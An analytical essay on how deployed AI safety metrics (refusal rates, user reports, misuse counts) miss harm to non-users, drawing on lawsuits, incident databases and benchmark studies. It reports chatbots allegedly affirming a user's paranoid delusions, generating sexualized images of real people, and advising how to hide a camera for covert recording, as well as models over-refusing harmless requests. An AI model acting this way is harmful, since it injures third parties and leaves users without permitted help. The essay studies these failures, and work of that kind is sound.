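# Measuring the Harm That AI Systems Do to Non-Users

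## What deployed AI systems are measured on, and who counts as a non-user

Companies judge the safety of their AI systems largely by numbers they collect themselves, such as how often a model refuses harmful requests, how many complaints they receive, and how many abusive accounts they find and close. These numbers cover requests and the people who make them. An AI system can also harm people who make no request, such as a pupil whose classmate uses an image editor to undress her in a photograph. Measuring harm to non-users means finding out how many are harmed, which groups they belong to, and whether the companies' own numbers would show the harm.

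In early August 2025, according to police, Stein-Erik Soelberg of Greenwich, Connecticut, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. He had spent months talking to OpenAI's ChatGPT. *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) describes hours of video he posted on YouTube in which the chatbot tells him that he isn't mentally ill and that people are conspiring against him. Adams's estate sued, alleging that ChatGPT had turned him against his mother, and that she "never used ChatGPT" and did not know what it was telling him. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and did not address its merits.

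Suppose the estate is right about all of it. Which of OpenAI's safety numbers would Adams's death have changed?

The *refusal rate* is the share of requests in a set that a model declines. The provider's staff or outside testers compute it on a prepared set, mostly to decide whether a model is fit to release. Adams's death adds no requests to that set. The public chats contain no talk of killing her, so even a test built from Soelberg's own messages might include few requests that a grader would say the model should refuse. A set that included delusional claims about relatives could detect the chatbot's behaviour, but it would still not record the death.

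A *user report* is a complaint made through the provider's reporting tool, usually by an account holder. Support or moderation staff use it to decide what to do about a particular output or account. According to the estate, Adams did not know there was anything to complain about, and the person who could see the conversations believed what was in them.

The *misuse count* is the number of accounts, requests or campaigns that a provider detected and acted on in a period. Enforcement staff produce it and use it to direct investigations and bans. The count would have risen by one if OpenAI had detected Soelberg's account and acted on it, but the killing alone does not change it.

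*Prevalence* is a social platform metric that estimates the share of views that went to rule-breaking content. Reviewers label a sample of views, and the platform's managers use the result to judge whether moderation is working overall. Private chats have no feed to sample. A YouTube video of a man scrolling through a conversation might have added a few views to the count if a reviewer had judged that it broke a rule.

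So it is quite possible that nothing changed in these *deployment metrics*, the numbers a provider uses to judge the safety of a released system. This single case doesn't show how often such things happen. Jay Edelson, the estate's lead lawyer, told The Independent that there are "a lot more incidents out there", but he has an interest in saying so and gave no figure. People keep filing lawsuits. Hindustan Times' *'She didn’t act alone'* (2026) covers a suit by James Gates, who survived an alleged poisoning and says ChatGPT helped his estranged wife plan his murder. But a lawsuit needs a survivor or an heir, some evidence and a willing lawyer, so the number of lawsuits is a poor guide to the number of victims.

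### Who counts as a non-user

A *non-user* is a person affected by an AI system or platform who did not choose to interact with it in the episode that harmed them. The definition specifies the episode because the same person can be a user in one and a non-user in another. Soelberg was a user and Adams was a non-user, though both died in the same episode. People harmed through their own conversations with a chatbot are users, no matter how severe the harm.

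In April 2026, a woman sued OpenAI as Jane Doe. Her complaint, Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), alleges that her ex-boyfriend used ChatGPT to write dozens of pseudo-clinical reports about her, one of which gave her an integrity score of 26% and him 96%. She says he sent such material to her family, friends and business associates. She counts as a non-user whether or not she had a ChatGPT account, because she took no part in those conversations.

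Unlike Adams, she may have left traces in the provider's numbers. By her account, OpenAI deactivated the man's account on August 28, 2025 for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, rejected his appeal the same day, and restored the account the next day with an apology. This could have raised a misuse count by one and then lowered it again, in a category unrelated to her. In November she emailed OpenAI's trust-and-safety and support addresses, got one reply, and heard nothing more. Such an email may or may not be counted as a user report. She knew what to report because he had been sending her the reports and blind-copying her on his emails to the company.

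After the suit, OpenAI said it was investigating and had blocked the relevant accounts, according to The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner’s delusions*. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that a court ordered the man's account to stay locked until May 6. The OECD's AI incident monitor, a public tally kept outside the company, includes her case in the entry *OpenAI Sued for ChatGPT's Role in Stalking and Harassment* (2026).

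Some people are harder to classify as users or non-users. Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of MuslimGirl.com, has an account on X, the social platform where people can summon Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) summarizes her complaint, which is unproven. She alleges that other users asked Grok, under a photograph she had posted, for sexualized versions of it, and that Grok posted them, including one without her hijab. She is a user of X but, in this episode, a non-user of Grok, so anyone applying the label has to specify the system as well as the person. Having an account also let her report the images, but she alleges that after she did, they were hidden from her and left visible to everyone else. If so, a count of reports acted on could rise while the harm continued.

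A person whom an organization judges with AI is also a non-user. For example, when an employer ranks job applicants with a screening model, the employer is the customer, and the applicants may never learn that the model exists. The classification is less clear if applicants must type their answers into a chatbot. They interact with the system, but they are still non-users under the definition because they have little choice if they want to be considered for the job. This is arguable, and an analyst who would rather treat anyone who interacts with a system as a user should count these applicants separately and say so.

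A child in a photograph that a parent uploads is a non-user, whatever the parent's purpose, because the child didn't choose to upload it. Usually this causes no harm, so there is nothing to count. When it does, the account holder may be the person causing it. Chen (2026), in *Another woman joins lawsuit accusing Grok of generating CSAM*, reported on a woman who alleges that Grok was used to make child sexual abuse material from her childhood photos. Datta (2026), in *Wyoming Woman Joins Lawsuit Against Elon Musk’s xAI*, reported that she accuses her stepfather. If her allegation is true, a reporting tool for account holders would have been available to him rather than to her.

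*Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems* (2026) cites a finer taxonomy of six stakeholder groups: system developers, data sources, data subjects, users, affected parties and regulators. Under this taxonomy, most non-users are data subjects or affected parties.

Economists use the term *externality* for harm that a product does to people who are not party to its use. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies the idea to models that make cyberattacks easier. The harm falls mainly on victims and institutions, and firms do not fully account for it when they decide on a release. A harmed user can cancel a subscription, and the provider may notice the lost revenue, but a non-user has no subscription to cancel. Safety metrics therefore have to capture harm to non-users that the market would partly reveal if it happened to users.

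Researchers saw early that safety testing was not set up to provide evidence of harm to non-users. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) collected the evaluations they knew of by October 2023 and sorted them into three layers: what a model can do, what happens when people interact with it, and how it affects larger systems such as society and the economy. Most tested model capabilities, and 75% tested text output, while few tested images and none tested video. A few thousand people shown in fabricated pictures would not fit easily into any of the three layers. Many of them never interact with the model or see what it made, and they are too few to show up as an effect on society, although the third layer can include smaller settings such as a clinic, and a school could be one. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel,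 Manzini and colleagues (2024) called for assistants to be designed with both users and non-users in mind, and also found that existing evaluations focused on the model.

### Numerators, denominators and coverage

A hypothetical example makes the counting terms easier to tell apart. In a country of 50 million people, users of an image editor make 1 billion edits a month. In 20,000 of those edits, someone sexualizes a real person without consent. These edits show 4,000 different people, of whom 3,000 belong to a group of 300,000 secondary pupils. Only 30% of the people targeted ever learn of it.

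A rate has a numerator, the number of things counted, and a denominator, the number of things they are counted out of. The same month gives very different rates:

| Numerator | Denominator | Monthly rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 sexualizing edits | 1 billion edits | 0.002%, or 1 in 50,000 |
| 4,000 people shown | 50 million residents | 0.008%, or 1 in 12,500 |
| 3,000 pupils shown | 300,000 pupils | 1%, or 1 in 100 |

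All of these are correct. The pupils are the *group at risk*, the people among whom the harm is concentrated, and their rate of harm is 125 times the national rate. *Concentrated harm* is harm that falls mostly on a small group, so that the rate in that group is far above the population's.

*Coverage* is the set of people or events that a metric could register. Suppose the editor has a reporting tool that accepts complaints only from the person shown. Of the 4,000 people, 2,800 never find out, so the tool cannot cover them. Even if the other 1,200 all complain, the *undercount*, the gap between the harm that occurred and the harm the metric registers, is 2,800 people. If the tool also requires an account, it cannot cover people without one.

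People inside the coverage can also go unregistered, because they know but don't bother to complain, or because nobody reads their email. Those losses add to the undercount, and better handling of complaints could recover them but not the 2,800.

A misuse count can include only what the provider is able to detect. A woman has sued OpenAI in Florida, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company says it could not have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to warn. This is a legal defence, not a finding about detection. But if OpenAI is right that it could not have known, any misuse count it kept before the shooting would not have included the plan.

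### Missing people and diluted groups

A provider's figures can miss harm to non-users because those people are not in the data, or because they are in the data but an average hides them. Either problem can occur without the other, though both affect the pupils in the example.

Suppose the image editor's staff classify every edit perfectly and log all 20,000 sexualizing edits. They publish a rate of 0.002%, and a reader concludes that the problem is tiny. The numerator includes every affected pupil, but dividing by a billion edits dilutes the group, so the published rate doesn't show that 1 in 100 pupils was affected.

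In another version of the example, the 4,000 people are spread evenly across the country, with no school, town or age group worse off than another. The provider counts only complaints from account holders, and none of the 4,000 has an account, so its count is zero. These people are missing from the data, not hidden by an average, since 1 in 12,500 would fairly describe everyone's risk if anybody had the figure.

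Dilution can happen to users too. An average over all users could hide harm to a small group in a mental-health crisis. Weidinger and colleagues argued that evaluators should ask for whom a system works well, as well as whether it works.

These two problems need very different fixes. When people are missing from the data, measuring harm to them requires a new source, such as a survey or a reporting channel open to people without accounts, because breaking down the existing data cannot add them. When a group is diluted in a larger population, the rate of harm has to be calculated over that group alone. The provider may already have records of the relevant events, but it also has to know who belongs to the group, and a log of edits does not show who attends a particular school.

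### What would count as a systematic undercount

The question is whether deployment metrics systematically undercount concentrated harm to non-users. A provider could fairly object that nobody offered the refusal rate as a count of victims. The question therefore applies to the refusal rate, or any other metric, only when someone treats a good score as evidence that few people are being hurt.

An undercount would be systematic if independent measurements of the same harm, over the same period and in the same unit, were repeatedly and substantially higher than the provider's metric, and if the way the provider produces the metric explained the gap. The units must match because 20,000 edits and 4,000 people are counts of the same month's harm, and the difference between them is not an undercount. To be a problem for non-users in particular, the gap should also be wider for them than for users.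 Dilution needs a separate test because a total can be complete and still be diluted. The evidence for dilution would be a group rate far above the published average, in a case where the provider or a regulator relied on that average.

Several findings would count against the claim. Independent measures might agree with the providers' figures once both use the same units. The gap might be just as wide for users, which would mean the metrics are equally poor for users and non-users. Providers might also overcount harm as well as undercount it, for example by treating ten reports of one image as ten harms or bans on innocent accounts as misuse. A provider that publishes nothing supplies no evidence for or against the claim. A steady undercount would also be less misleading than one that drifted. A tool that always detected 30% of victims would still show correctly whether this month was worse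 than the last, though its total would understate the number of people hurt by a factor of more than three.

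## Listing the people outside the user base who can be harmed

An analyst cannot tell whom a metric leaves out without a list of the people the system could harm. The analyst makes this list before counting anything, using a description of the product and some knowledge of past cases, and does not need access to the provider's data.

Starting from what the system does works better than starting from its known technical faults. OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes a list of ten major risks in applications built on language models. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares that list with a large collection of incidents. More than a third of the labelled incidents, 2,394 in all, fell outside the list's scope, including facial recognition that misidentified people and hiring tools that discriminated. An analyst working only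 from a list of language-model vulnerabilities might therefore leave out job applicants.

The procedure has three steps:

1. Write down each function of the system. Include functions that run without anyone requesting them, such as ranking posts, screening uploads and training on customers' data.
2. For each function, ask who could be the *subject* of an output, the *target* of something a user does with it, the *recipient* of an automated action, or a member of a *group* that it could turn others against.
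3. Next to each answer, write down the group at risk and where to find its size.

An entry belongs on the list even if nobody has documented a case, and a blank in place of a number means that nobody has measured the harm. One person can fall under several entries. A pupil whose classmate makes a fake nude picture of her and then sends it to her should be listed as both a subject and a target, but a count of victims should include her only once.

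### A case for each route

The subject of an output is a person it shows, imitates or describes. In 2023 a journalist using ChatGPT received a false claim that a lawsuit accused Mark Walters, an American radio host, of embezzlement. The journalist didn't believe it. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and in 2025 a Georgia court ruled for the company.

Pictures can lead to the same kind of dispute. According to the OECD's incident monitor, the Socialist Party of Galicia circulated an AI-generated image in November 2026 that falsely showed Miguel Tellado, a politician from a rival party, at a meeting. The party withdrew the image, and Tellado announced a defamation action against the party. The company behind the image generator might never hear of the dispute. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) recorded defamation, libel or slander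 22 times in a set of 499 incidents.

A user can also harm someone who does not appear in any output. *Not My Voice!* (Hutiri, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang, 2024) describes scams in which a synthetic voice convinced grandparents that a grandchild had just had an accident. The grandchild is the subject and the grandparent, who loses the money, is the target. Organizations can also be targets. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) mentions a $25.6 million scam aided by general-purpose AI.

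Sometimes a system affects a stranger whom no user wants to harm. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, has an entry for Shaun Thompson, who reportedly walked past a police facial recognition van near London Bridge in February 2024. Officers arrested him almost immediately because the software had reportedly mistaken him for a suspect. Although people made the arrest, he is a recipient of an automated action because the software's match prompted it. The owner of a website that an AI agent damages would also belong in this category, as would residents of a street to which a navigation app diverts traffic.

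An output can turn people against others without naming them, which makes those it targets the easiest to forget. Hutiri and colleagues list an incident in which members of the online forum 4chan cloned celebrities' voices to spread violent, transphobic, homophobic and racist content. That content attacked people other than the celebrities. Li and colleagues cite a similar case, in which high-school students made a deepfake of their principal threatening Black students. They classify it as defamation, which is a harm to the principal, so the Black students need a separate entry in the list.

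Many non-users who can be harmed are *indirect stakeholders*, a term from value sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and her colleagues developed from the 1990s. *Direct stakeholders* interact with a system or its output, and indirect stakeholders are everyone else whom its use affects. Designers who use this approach are meant to consider both. *Rethinking Optimization* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2025) similarly distinguishes internal stakeholders, who take part in an optimization process, from external stakeholders, whom it affects indirectly. It adds that an organization can also impose externalities on its own people if it leaves out their interests. The staff whose shifts a scheduling system sets therefore belong on the list, even though their employer chose the system.

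### What 499 incidents show

Incident databases provide most of the evidence on who gets harmed across many kinds of AI. Li and colleagues used two, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, both of which take submissions and have people review them. They left out the OECD's monitor because software compiles it and its definition of an incident is broader. They went through the combined entries by hand and kept the 499 in which generative AI was at fault.

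For each incident, two of the researchers recorded the type of output, up to two kinds of affected stakeholder, up to two harms, and every failure that contributed. They trained together on a random 10% of the incidents, coded the rest separately, and discussed each disagreement until they agreed. If a report didn't establish whether anyone had been harmed, they coded the worst case. If an incident involved more than two harms, they kept the two most severe, judging severity partly by the scale of the affected stakeholder. This rule favours harms to communities and society over harms to a single user, so it may have understated the harm to users.

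They defined *interacting* stakeholders as those who directly and intentionally interacted with the system: individual end users, organizations that used it, and developers or deployers. *Non-interacting* stakeholders were individuals and organizations beyond the end user, communities, and society as a whole.

Most incidents harmed non-interacting stakeholders. The paper shows the split in a bar chart without an overall percentage, but it gives counts for particular harms. The largest category, "autonomy" harms, had 178 occurrences. Of these, 108 were impersonation or identity theft and 69 were losses of copyright or of rights over one's own likeness. In all but one case, the harm fell on individuals or organizations beyond the end user. Sexualization occurred 46 times. Only reputational harms tended to fall on interacting stakeholders.

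Malicious use was the most common failure and contributed to 198 incidents, or about 40%. Hallucination, in which a model presents false information as fact, contributed to 56.

These two failures mostly hurt different people. Li and colleagues most often linked harm to interacting stakeholders to hallucination, and harm to non-interacting stakeholders to malicious use or to use of AI that other people didn't know about or want. This is why tests of a model's capabilities mostly cover harm to users. Such a test grades the model's responses to prompts. It can catch an invented court case because the error is in the output, and that error is likely to harm the lawyer who prompted the model. A recording of a synthetic voice saying "I've had an accident" is much harder to grade, because the same recording could be a line from a radio play. Whether it does harm depends on who hears it and what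 the caller asks for next.

Hutiri and colleagues make a related distinction between testable harms, such as a model giving dangerous or false information, and non-testable ones, such as financial loss or the abuse of public services. Some risks to non-users can still be tested. For example, a tester can ask an image editor to undress a real person in a photograph, and a refusal is a good sign for non-users.

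### Do AI systems mostly harm their users?

An earlier analysis, *Decoding Real-World Artificial Intelligence Incidents* (Velázquez and colleagues, 2024), used language models to classify 639 incident reports covering many kinds of AI and found the opposite pattern. By Li and colleagues' summary, the vast majority of the incidents harmed the person directly interacting with the system, and most of the harms were not malicious. Li and colleagues explain the difference by arguing that generative AI makes it easy to harm other people, while older kinds of AI tend to fail the people using them. They cite Hutiri and colleagues in support.

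That support is weaker than it looks. Hutiri and colleagues studied 35 speech-generation incidents from 2019 to 2023 and sorted the affected people by whether they were the subject of a system, interacted with it, suffered due to it, or were excluded from it. They state that most harms fall under "suffers due to", but this refers to types of harm in their taxonomy, not incidents or victims. Going by the incident numbers they list, 19 of the 35 involved an affected person who interacted with a speech generator.

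However, Hutiri and colleagues use "interact" very broadly, to include relatives who hear a dead person's voice, police officers who act on a fake call, and grandparents who pay a scammer. In eight of the 19 incidents, the synthetic voice deceived the person who heard it. By their definition, a deceived grandparent interacts with the system. In value sensitive design, she is a direct stakeholder because she dealt with the system's output. Under the definition that Li and colleagues use, she is non-interacting because she did not intend to interact with the system. She is also a non-user in the sense defined earlier.

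A difference like this might explain the result that Velázquez and colleagues got, but Li and colleagues don't report how the earlier study defined direct interaction. If that definition included anyone a system acts on, then Shaun Thompson interacted with the facial recognition van, and a pedestrian interacts with the self-driving car that hits her. Reclassifying people like them could move a lot of incidents from one category to the other. But the two studies also covered different technologies, and software did the coding in one while two people did it in the other. Coding a single set of incidents under both definitions would separate these explanations, and someone could do this with the coded data that Li and colleagues have published.

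### Newer analyses and the limits of the databases

Incident collections have grown quickly since these studies, but the newer analyses don't update the split between users and non-users. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) assembled 9,001 incidents recorded between January 2016 and September 2026. It labelled each victim as an individual, a group, an organization, society or nature, but not by whether the victim had used the system. The labels therefore don't show that the victim was a user in one of its examples and a non-user in another. In the first, a student was talking to Google's Gemini chatbot when it told them to die. In the second, independent Turkish media outlets lost 60–80% of their traffic because changes to Google's search algorithms affected other people's searches.

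In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) found 286 workplace incidents among 1,256 in the AI Incident Database. They compared the systems involved with what 202 workers and 197 developers said they would want for the same tasks. For a hiring tool, this method includes people who know the work of hiring, but not the applicants whom the tool rejects.

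Better incident report forms could help researchers distinguish harmed users from harmed non-users. The AI Incident Database's editorial guide defines a harmed party as anyone who suffered the consequence or a credible near miss, whether or not they used the system. On a model report form in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), the reporter describes the impacted parties and how the incident affected them. Adding a tick box for "used the system in this episode" would let researchers calculate each group's share without guessing.

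A limit that is harder to remove is that an incident usually has to attract a journalist or a volunteer before it gets into a database. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* says that the monitor detects incidents from news outlets. According to the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which classifies reports from the AI Incident Database, voluntary reporting makes some sampling bias inevitable. Companies report few incidents themselves. Of the 1,901 incidents for which Allmendinger and colleagues had company filings from before and after the event, the companies had reported only 33, or 1.7%. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), a study of 202 privacy and ethical incidents, also finds that developers and users report too little.

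It is unclear whether the press's selection of incidents raises or lowers the recorded share of non-interacting victims. Li and colleagues suspect that the press over-reports sensational subjects such as deepfake impersonation, which would raise it. But a pupil who never learns about a fake picture of herself can't tell a reporter about it. Allmendinger and colleagues add that the databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies, so a small undressing app in another language may get little attention however many people it harms.

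Gradual harm is also likely to be missing from the two databases Li and colleagues used, because both treat an incident as a single event, and AIAAIC specifies that it should be sudden. A voice actor who loses a little more work each month doesn't fit that definition, and neither does a user who slowly becomes isolated or stops thinking critically. Li and colleagues note that some of these gradual harms may fall mostly on end users, so including them could shrink the non-user share.

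Databases count incidents, not victims, and the AI Incident Database treats an ongoing episode as one incident. Suppose the hypothetical image editor produces sexualized images of 4,000 people in a month, and the episode makes the news and becomes one entry. A chatbot user who follows bad medical advice becomes another. Non-users would then account for half of the incidents but 4,000 of the 4,001 victims. The databases also don't record how many people a system left unharmed, so we can't use them to calculate a rate of harm. The 40% figure for malicious use is a share of reported incidents, not the share of AI use that is malicious.

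An analyst can still use the databases to check a list, because one well-documented case is enough to show that a route to harm exists. After drafting the list, the analyst can search for incidents involving each of the system's functions and add anyone who is missing.

### A completed list for the image editor

Assume that the hypothetical editor can alter photographs and place people in new scenes. It also trains on uploads, and it screens them automatically and refers suspected child abuse to the police. A first version of its list might look like this:

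| Function | Who could suffer harm | Route | Group at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altering a photograph of a person | The person shown, including a child in a relative's upload | Subject | Secondary pupils (300,000) |
| Altering a photograph of a person | A parent whom a user blackmails with a fake picture of their child | Target | Parents of those pupils |
| Altering a photograph of an object | A shop that refunds a customer for faked damage | Target | Shops that accept photographs as proof |
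| Placing people in a new scene | Someone whom the picture falsely shows committing a crime | Subject | Teachers, local politicians |
| Placing people in a new scene | Members of a minority whom a faked crime scene blames | Group | That minority in the town where the picture spreads |
| Screening uploads and referring some to the police | Parents whom officers question over an innocent bath photo that a grandparent uploaded | Recipient | Families with young children |
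| Training on uploads | Someone whose face turns up in a stranger's picture | Subject | Everyone in the uploaded photographs |

Only the top row has counts so far, with 4,000 people in a month, 3,000 of them pupils. The other 1,000 may include another group at risk, such as teachers, and the analyst should check before treating them as random members of the public. The provider's records of abusive edits won't supply all the missing counts, because some cases, such as the bath photo, involve no abusive edit.

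## Working out what refusal rates, user reports and misuse counts leave out

Only one row of the image editor's list has numbers so far. To fill in the others, a provider would probably start with the figures it already collects. How useful these are depends on what each figure counts and who can add to it.

| Metric | How the provider computes it | Unit | Who can add an entry |
|---|---|---|---|
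| Refusal rate | Requests declined ÷ requests in the test set | A request | The people who write the test set |
| User reports | Complaints received in a period | A complaint | Anyone who knows of the harm and can use the reporting tool |
| Misuse count | Accounts, requests or campaigns detected and acted on in a period | An account, a request or a campaign | The provider's detection software and reviewers |

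Refusal rates, user reports and misuse counts do not count harmed people. Providers can count people when those people are their own users. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of the people using ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Its estimates per message were lower, at 0.05% and 0.01%. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers the company's first report on teenagers' use of the chatbot, which also concerns users.

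Estimates like these might have included Stein-Erik Soelberg while he was alive, but they could not have included his mother, because they cover only people who use ChatGPT.

### Refusal rates

A model that declines 490 of the 500 harmful requests in a test set has a refusal rate of 98% and an unsafe response rate of 2%.

Many of the test requests used to measure refusal rates concern harm to people other than the user. In *Safety for Whom?*, Han, Jeon and colleagues (2026) varied who was at risk across 2,902 harmful queries for assistants built into devices such as smart glasses. Each query pairs a first-person video clip of 3 to 10 seconds with a spoken request. The person at risk may be the user wearing the device, someone visible in the clip, someone elsewhere, or nobody in particular. The researchers scored a response as unsafe if it gave usable help, and they counted a warning that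 withheld such help as a refusal.

These are the unsafe response rates for four of the ten models tested. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live answered in speech and the others in text.

| Model | Wearer at risk | Person in view | Person elsewhere | Nobody in particular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 17.7% | 10.6% | 16.5% | 22.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 50.1% | 42.2% | 43.3% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.0% | 57.1% | 54.5% | 66.4% |
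| Gemma 4 E4B | 62.9% | 50.7% | 47.8% | 59.1% |

Three of the four models gave unsafe help more often when the wearer was at risk than when someone in view was, and for Gemini 3 Flash the two rates were about equal. These results don't fit the idea that models protect their users and neglect everyone else. Han and colleagues suggest that models may treat a risk to the user as a personal choice. Someone who had only Muse Spark's pooled rate of 15.9% could not tell whether it protected wearers or the people in view better.

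The researchers also tested whether each model understood the harm, separately from whether it refused, by asking it what the user wanted to do, who could get hurt, how, and with what result. Gemini 3 Flash understood 70.7% of the requests and answered about half of those anyway. In one example, it correctly worked out that a user wanted to record someone secretly, then suggested hiding the camera "among the potted plants". Across the models, the refusal rate was 50.2% for requests that the model understood and 24.4% for the rest. A model that refuses a request without understanding the harm might not refuse if the user worded it differently.

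Even a benchmark this careful doesn't record outcomes or victims, so a model's score stays the same whether a similar failure after release harms one person or a hundred.

Most AI safety benchmarks measure harm crudely. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that 81% test only risks that the designers defined in advance, 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates, and 68% use single exchanges between a user and a model. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels. The reviewers coded the benchmarks by hand and treat the exact counts as indicative.

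Each of these habits makes it harder to learn about harm to non-users. With pass-or-fail grading, a model that makes a fake nude image of a classmate in one test out of 50 gets the same score as a model that writes an insulting limerick in one test out of 50. Tests made up of single exchanges leave out conversations like Soelberg's, which went on for months. Designers who define the risks in advance can include only the victims they think of, so a list of the people a system could harm is useful for writing tests as well as counting victims.

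To get from a refusal rate to an amount of harm, an analyst also needs to know how often people make such requests. Yu and colleagues propose a conversion:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests that are of this kind

Suppose that users of the hypothetical image editor try to sexualize a real person 1 million times a month, which is about 0.1% of all requests, and that the model refuses 98% of these attempts. The other 2% are the 20,000 sexualizing edits in the example, or about 0.002% of all requests. If the attempts double and the refusal rate stays at 98%, the number of sexualizing edits rises to 40,000.

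Yu and colleagues applied the formula to four kinds of request to Claude 3 Haiku, an older model. Its refusal rates ranged from 80.6% for violence and extremism to 97.8% for self-harm, so it failed to refuse about nine times as often in the first category as in the second. The calibrated frequencies differ far more. For self-harm, the formula gives about one unsafe response per 90,000 queries. The printed figures for violence and for sexual content don't multiply to the stated results, apparently because two entries were swapped. On either reading, the most frequent kind of failure is roughly 800 to 1,000 times as common as failure on self-harm.

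In a second demonstration, Yu and colleagues estimated the potential harm when US teenagers talk to a chatbot about suicide attempts. The models gpt-5.6-sol and claude-sonnet-5 both gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. But the estimated potential harm from gpt-5.6-sol was about 14 times as large, mostly because far more teenagers use it. These are rough estimates of exposure, and Yu and colleagues say they don't give the number of people harmed.

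Even a calibrated frequency counts responses, so estimating the number of victims takes another step. In the image editor example, 20,000 edits show 4,000 people, an average of five edits per person. With another product, a single response could harm hundreds of people or none.

Retries can make refusal rates misleading. If a user rewords a request for a fake picture after each of nine refusals and gets the picture on the tenth try, the system has refused 90% of the requests but still produced the picture. A test set that contains each request once would record a pass or a fail depending on which wording the testers chose.

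A model can also have a high refusal rate because it refuses harmless requests. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) measured how often 21 open-weight models refused harmless requests and how often they complied with harmful ones. The two rates were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.032). One model, Airavata, refused 40.7% of the harmless requests and still gave unsafe answers to 11.7% of the harmful ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B stayed below 1% on both. With only 21 models, the data could also fit a moderate correlation in either direction, and most of the models are small and old. But the individual cases show that when a provider reports one refusal rate over a mixture of harmless and harmful requests, readers can learn very little from it.

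Al Hasan and Biswas also found that the rate of unsafe answers varied with the group a prompt attacked. On a set of hate speech prompts, Airavata's rate reached 8.99% for prompts about people with mental disabilities, the highest for any group and model in the study. The people such an answer insults are usually not the ones who asked for it, so even before a product is released, an average over groups can hide harm concentrated on some non-users.

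Like refusal tests, many other measures of AI ethics focus on models and their outputs. In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) collected 791 measures of AI ethics from 257 papers, mostly from 2017 to 2023. They found that 57% of the measures assessed the model and 43% its output, with some overlap, and that many were disconnected from where people experience harm.

### User reports

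Ten complaints about one picture count as ten user reports, and one complaint about ten pictures may count as one.

Before a non-user can add to this total, they have to learn of the harm, trace it to the service, find a reporting channel that is open to them, and decide to use it. The expected number of reports is therefore a product:

reports = people harmed × share who learn of it × share of those who trace it × share of those who find an open channel × share of those who report

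Each share applies only to the people who got through the previous step. In the image editor example, 30% of the people targeted learn of the image. This percentage and the others below are invented.

| Step | Share who get through | People remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Someone makes a sexualized image of them | – | 4,000 |
| They learn of the image | 30% | 1,200 |
| They trace it to the service | 50% | 600 |
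| They find an open channel | 40% | 240 |
| They report it | 50% | 120 |

The provider receives 120 reports about 4,000 people, or 3%.

Suppose the editor also harms 4,000 of its own users in the same month, by turning their ordinary selfies into sexual images they didn't ask for. These people know which service they were using, and it has a reporting tool for them. If 80% notice what happened and 10% of those complain, the provider receives 320 reports, equal to 8% of the users harmed.

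In this example, the editor harms equal numbers of users and non-users. Non-users are five times as likely as users to report harm when they have the chance, but the provider still hears from fewer than half as many non-users as users. A manager who compared the totals would wrongly conclude that the editor harms users 2.7 times as often as non-users.

Opening the channel to everyone who traces the image would raise non-users' reports from 120 to 300. Their reporting rate would then be 7.5%, still slightly below the rate for users, and the metric would still miss the 2,800 people who never learn of the images. The overall rate can be low even if no single step is very bad. If 80% of people got through each of the four steps, only 41% would report.

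The step at which most people drop out depends on the harm. A grandparent who pays a scammer will probably find out that the money is gone, but may never learn that the voice on the phone was synthetic, let alone whose software made it. Shaun Thompson, whom police stopped near London Bridge after a reported facial recognition error, knew at once that something had gone wrong. He would have had trouble at a later step, because the software's customer was the police.

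An analyst can't estimate the number of victims from the number of reports without knowing what share of victims report. A total of 120 reports could mean 4,000 victims if 3% report, or 1,200 if 10% do. Comparing reports from one month to the next is safer, but only if that share stays the same.

There is often no total for complaints from the public. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page, for example, gives figures for government data requests and child safety reports in the first half of 2026, and links to separate reports on the EU's Digital Services Act, but has no headline figure for public complaints.

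### Misuse counts

Software flags an account or a conversation, a person may review the flag, and the provider may then act. For accounts, the formula is roughly:

misuse count = accounts flagged × share reviewed × share of those on which the provider acts

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, from April 2026, describes how reviewers assess flagged activity. They decide whether it breaks the company's policies, whether it suggests that the user may commit violence, and whether they can dismiss it as low risk. When OpenAI bans a user, it may also ban that person's other accounts, so a count of bans can include the same person several times.

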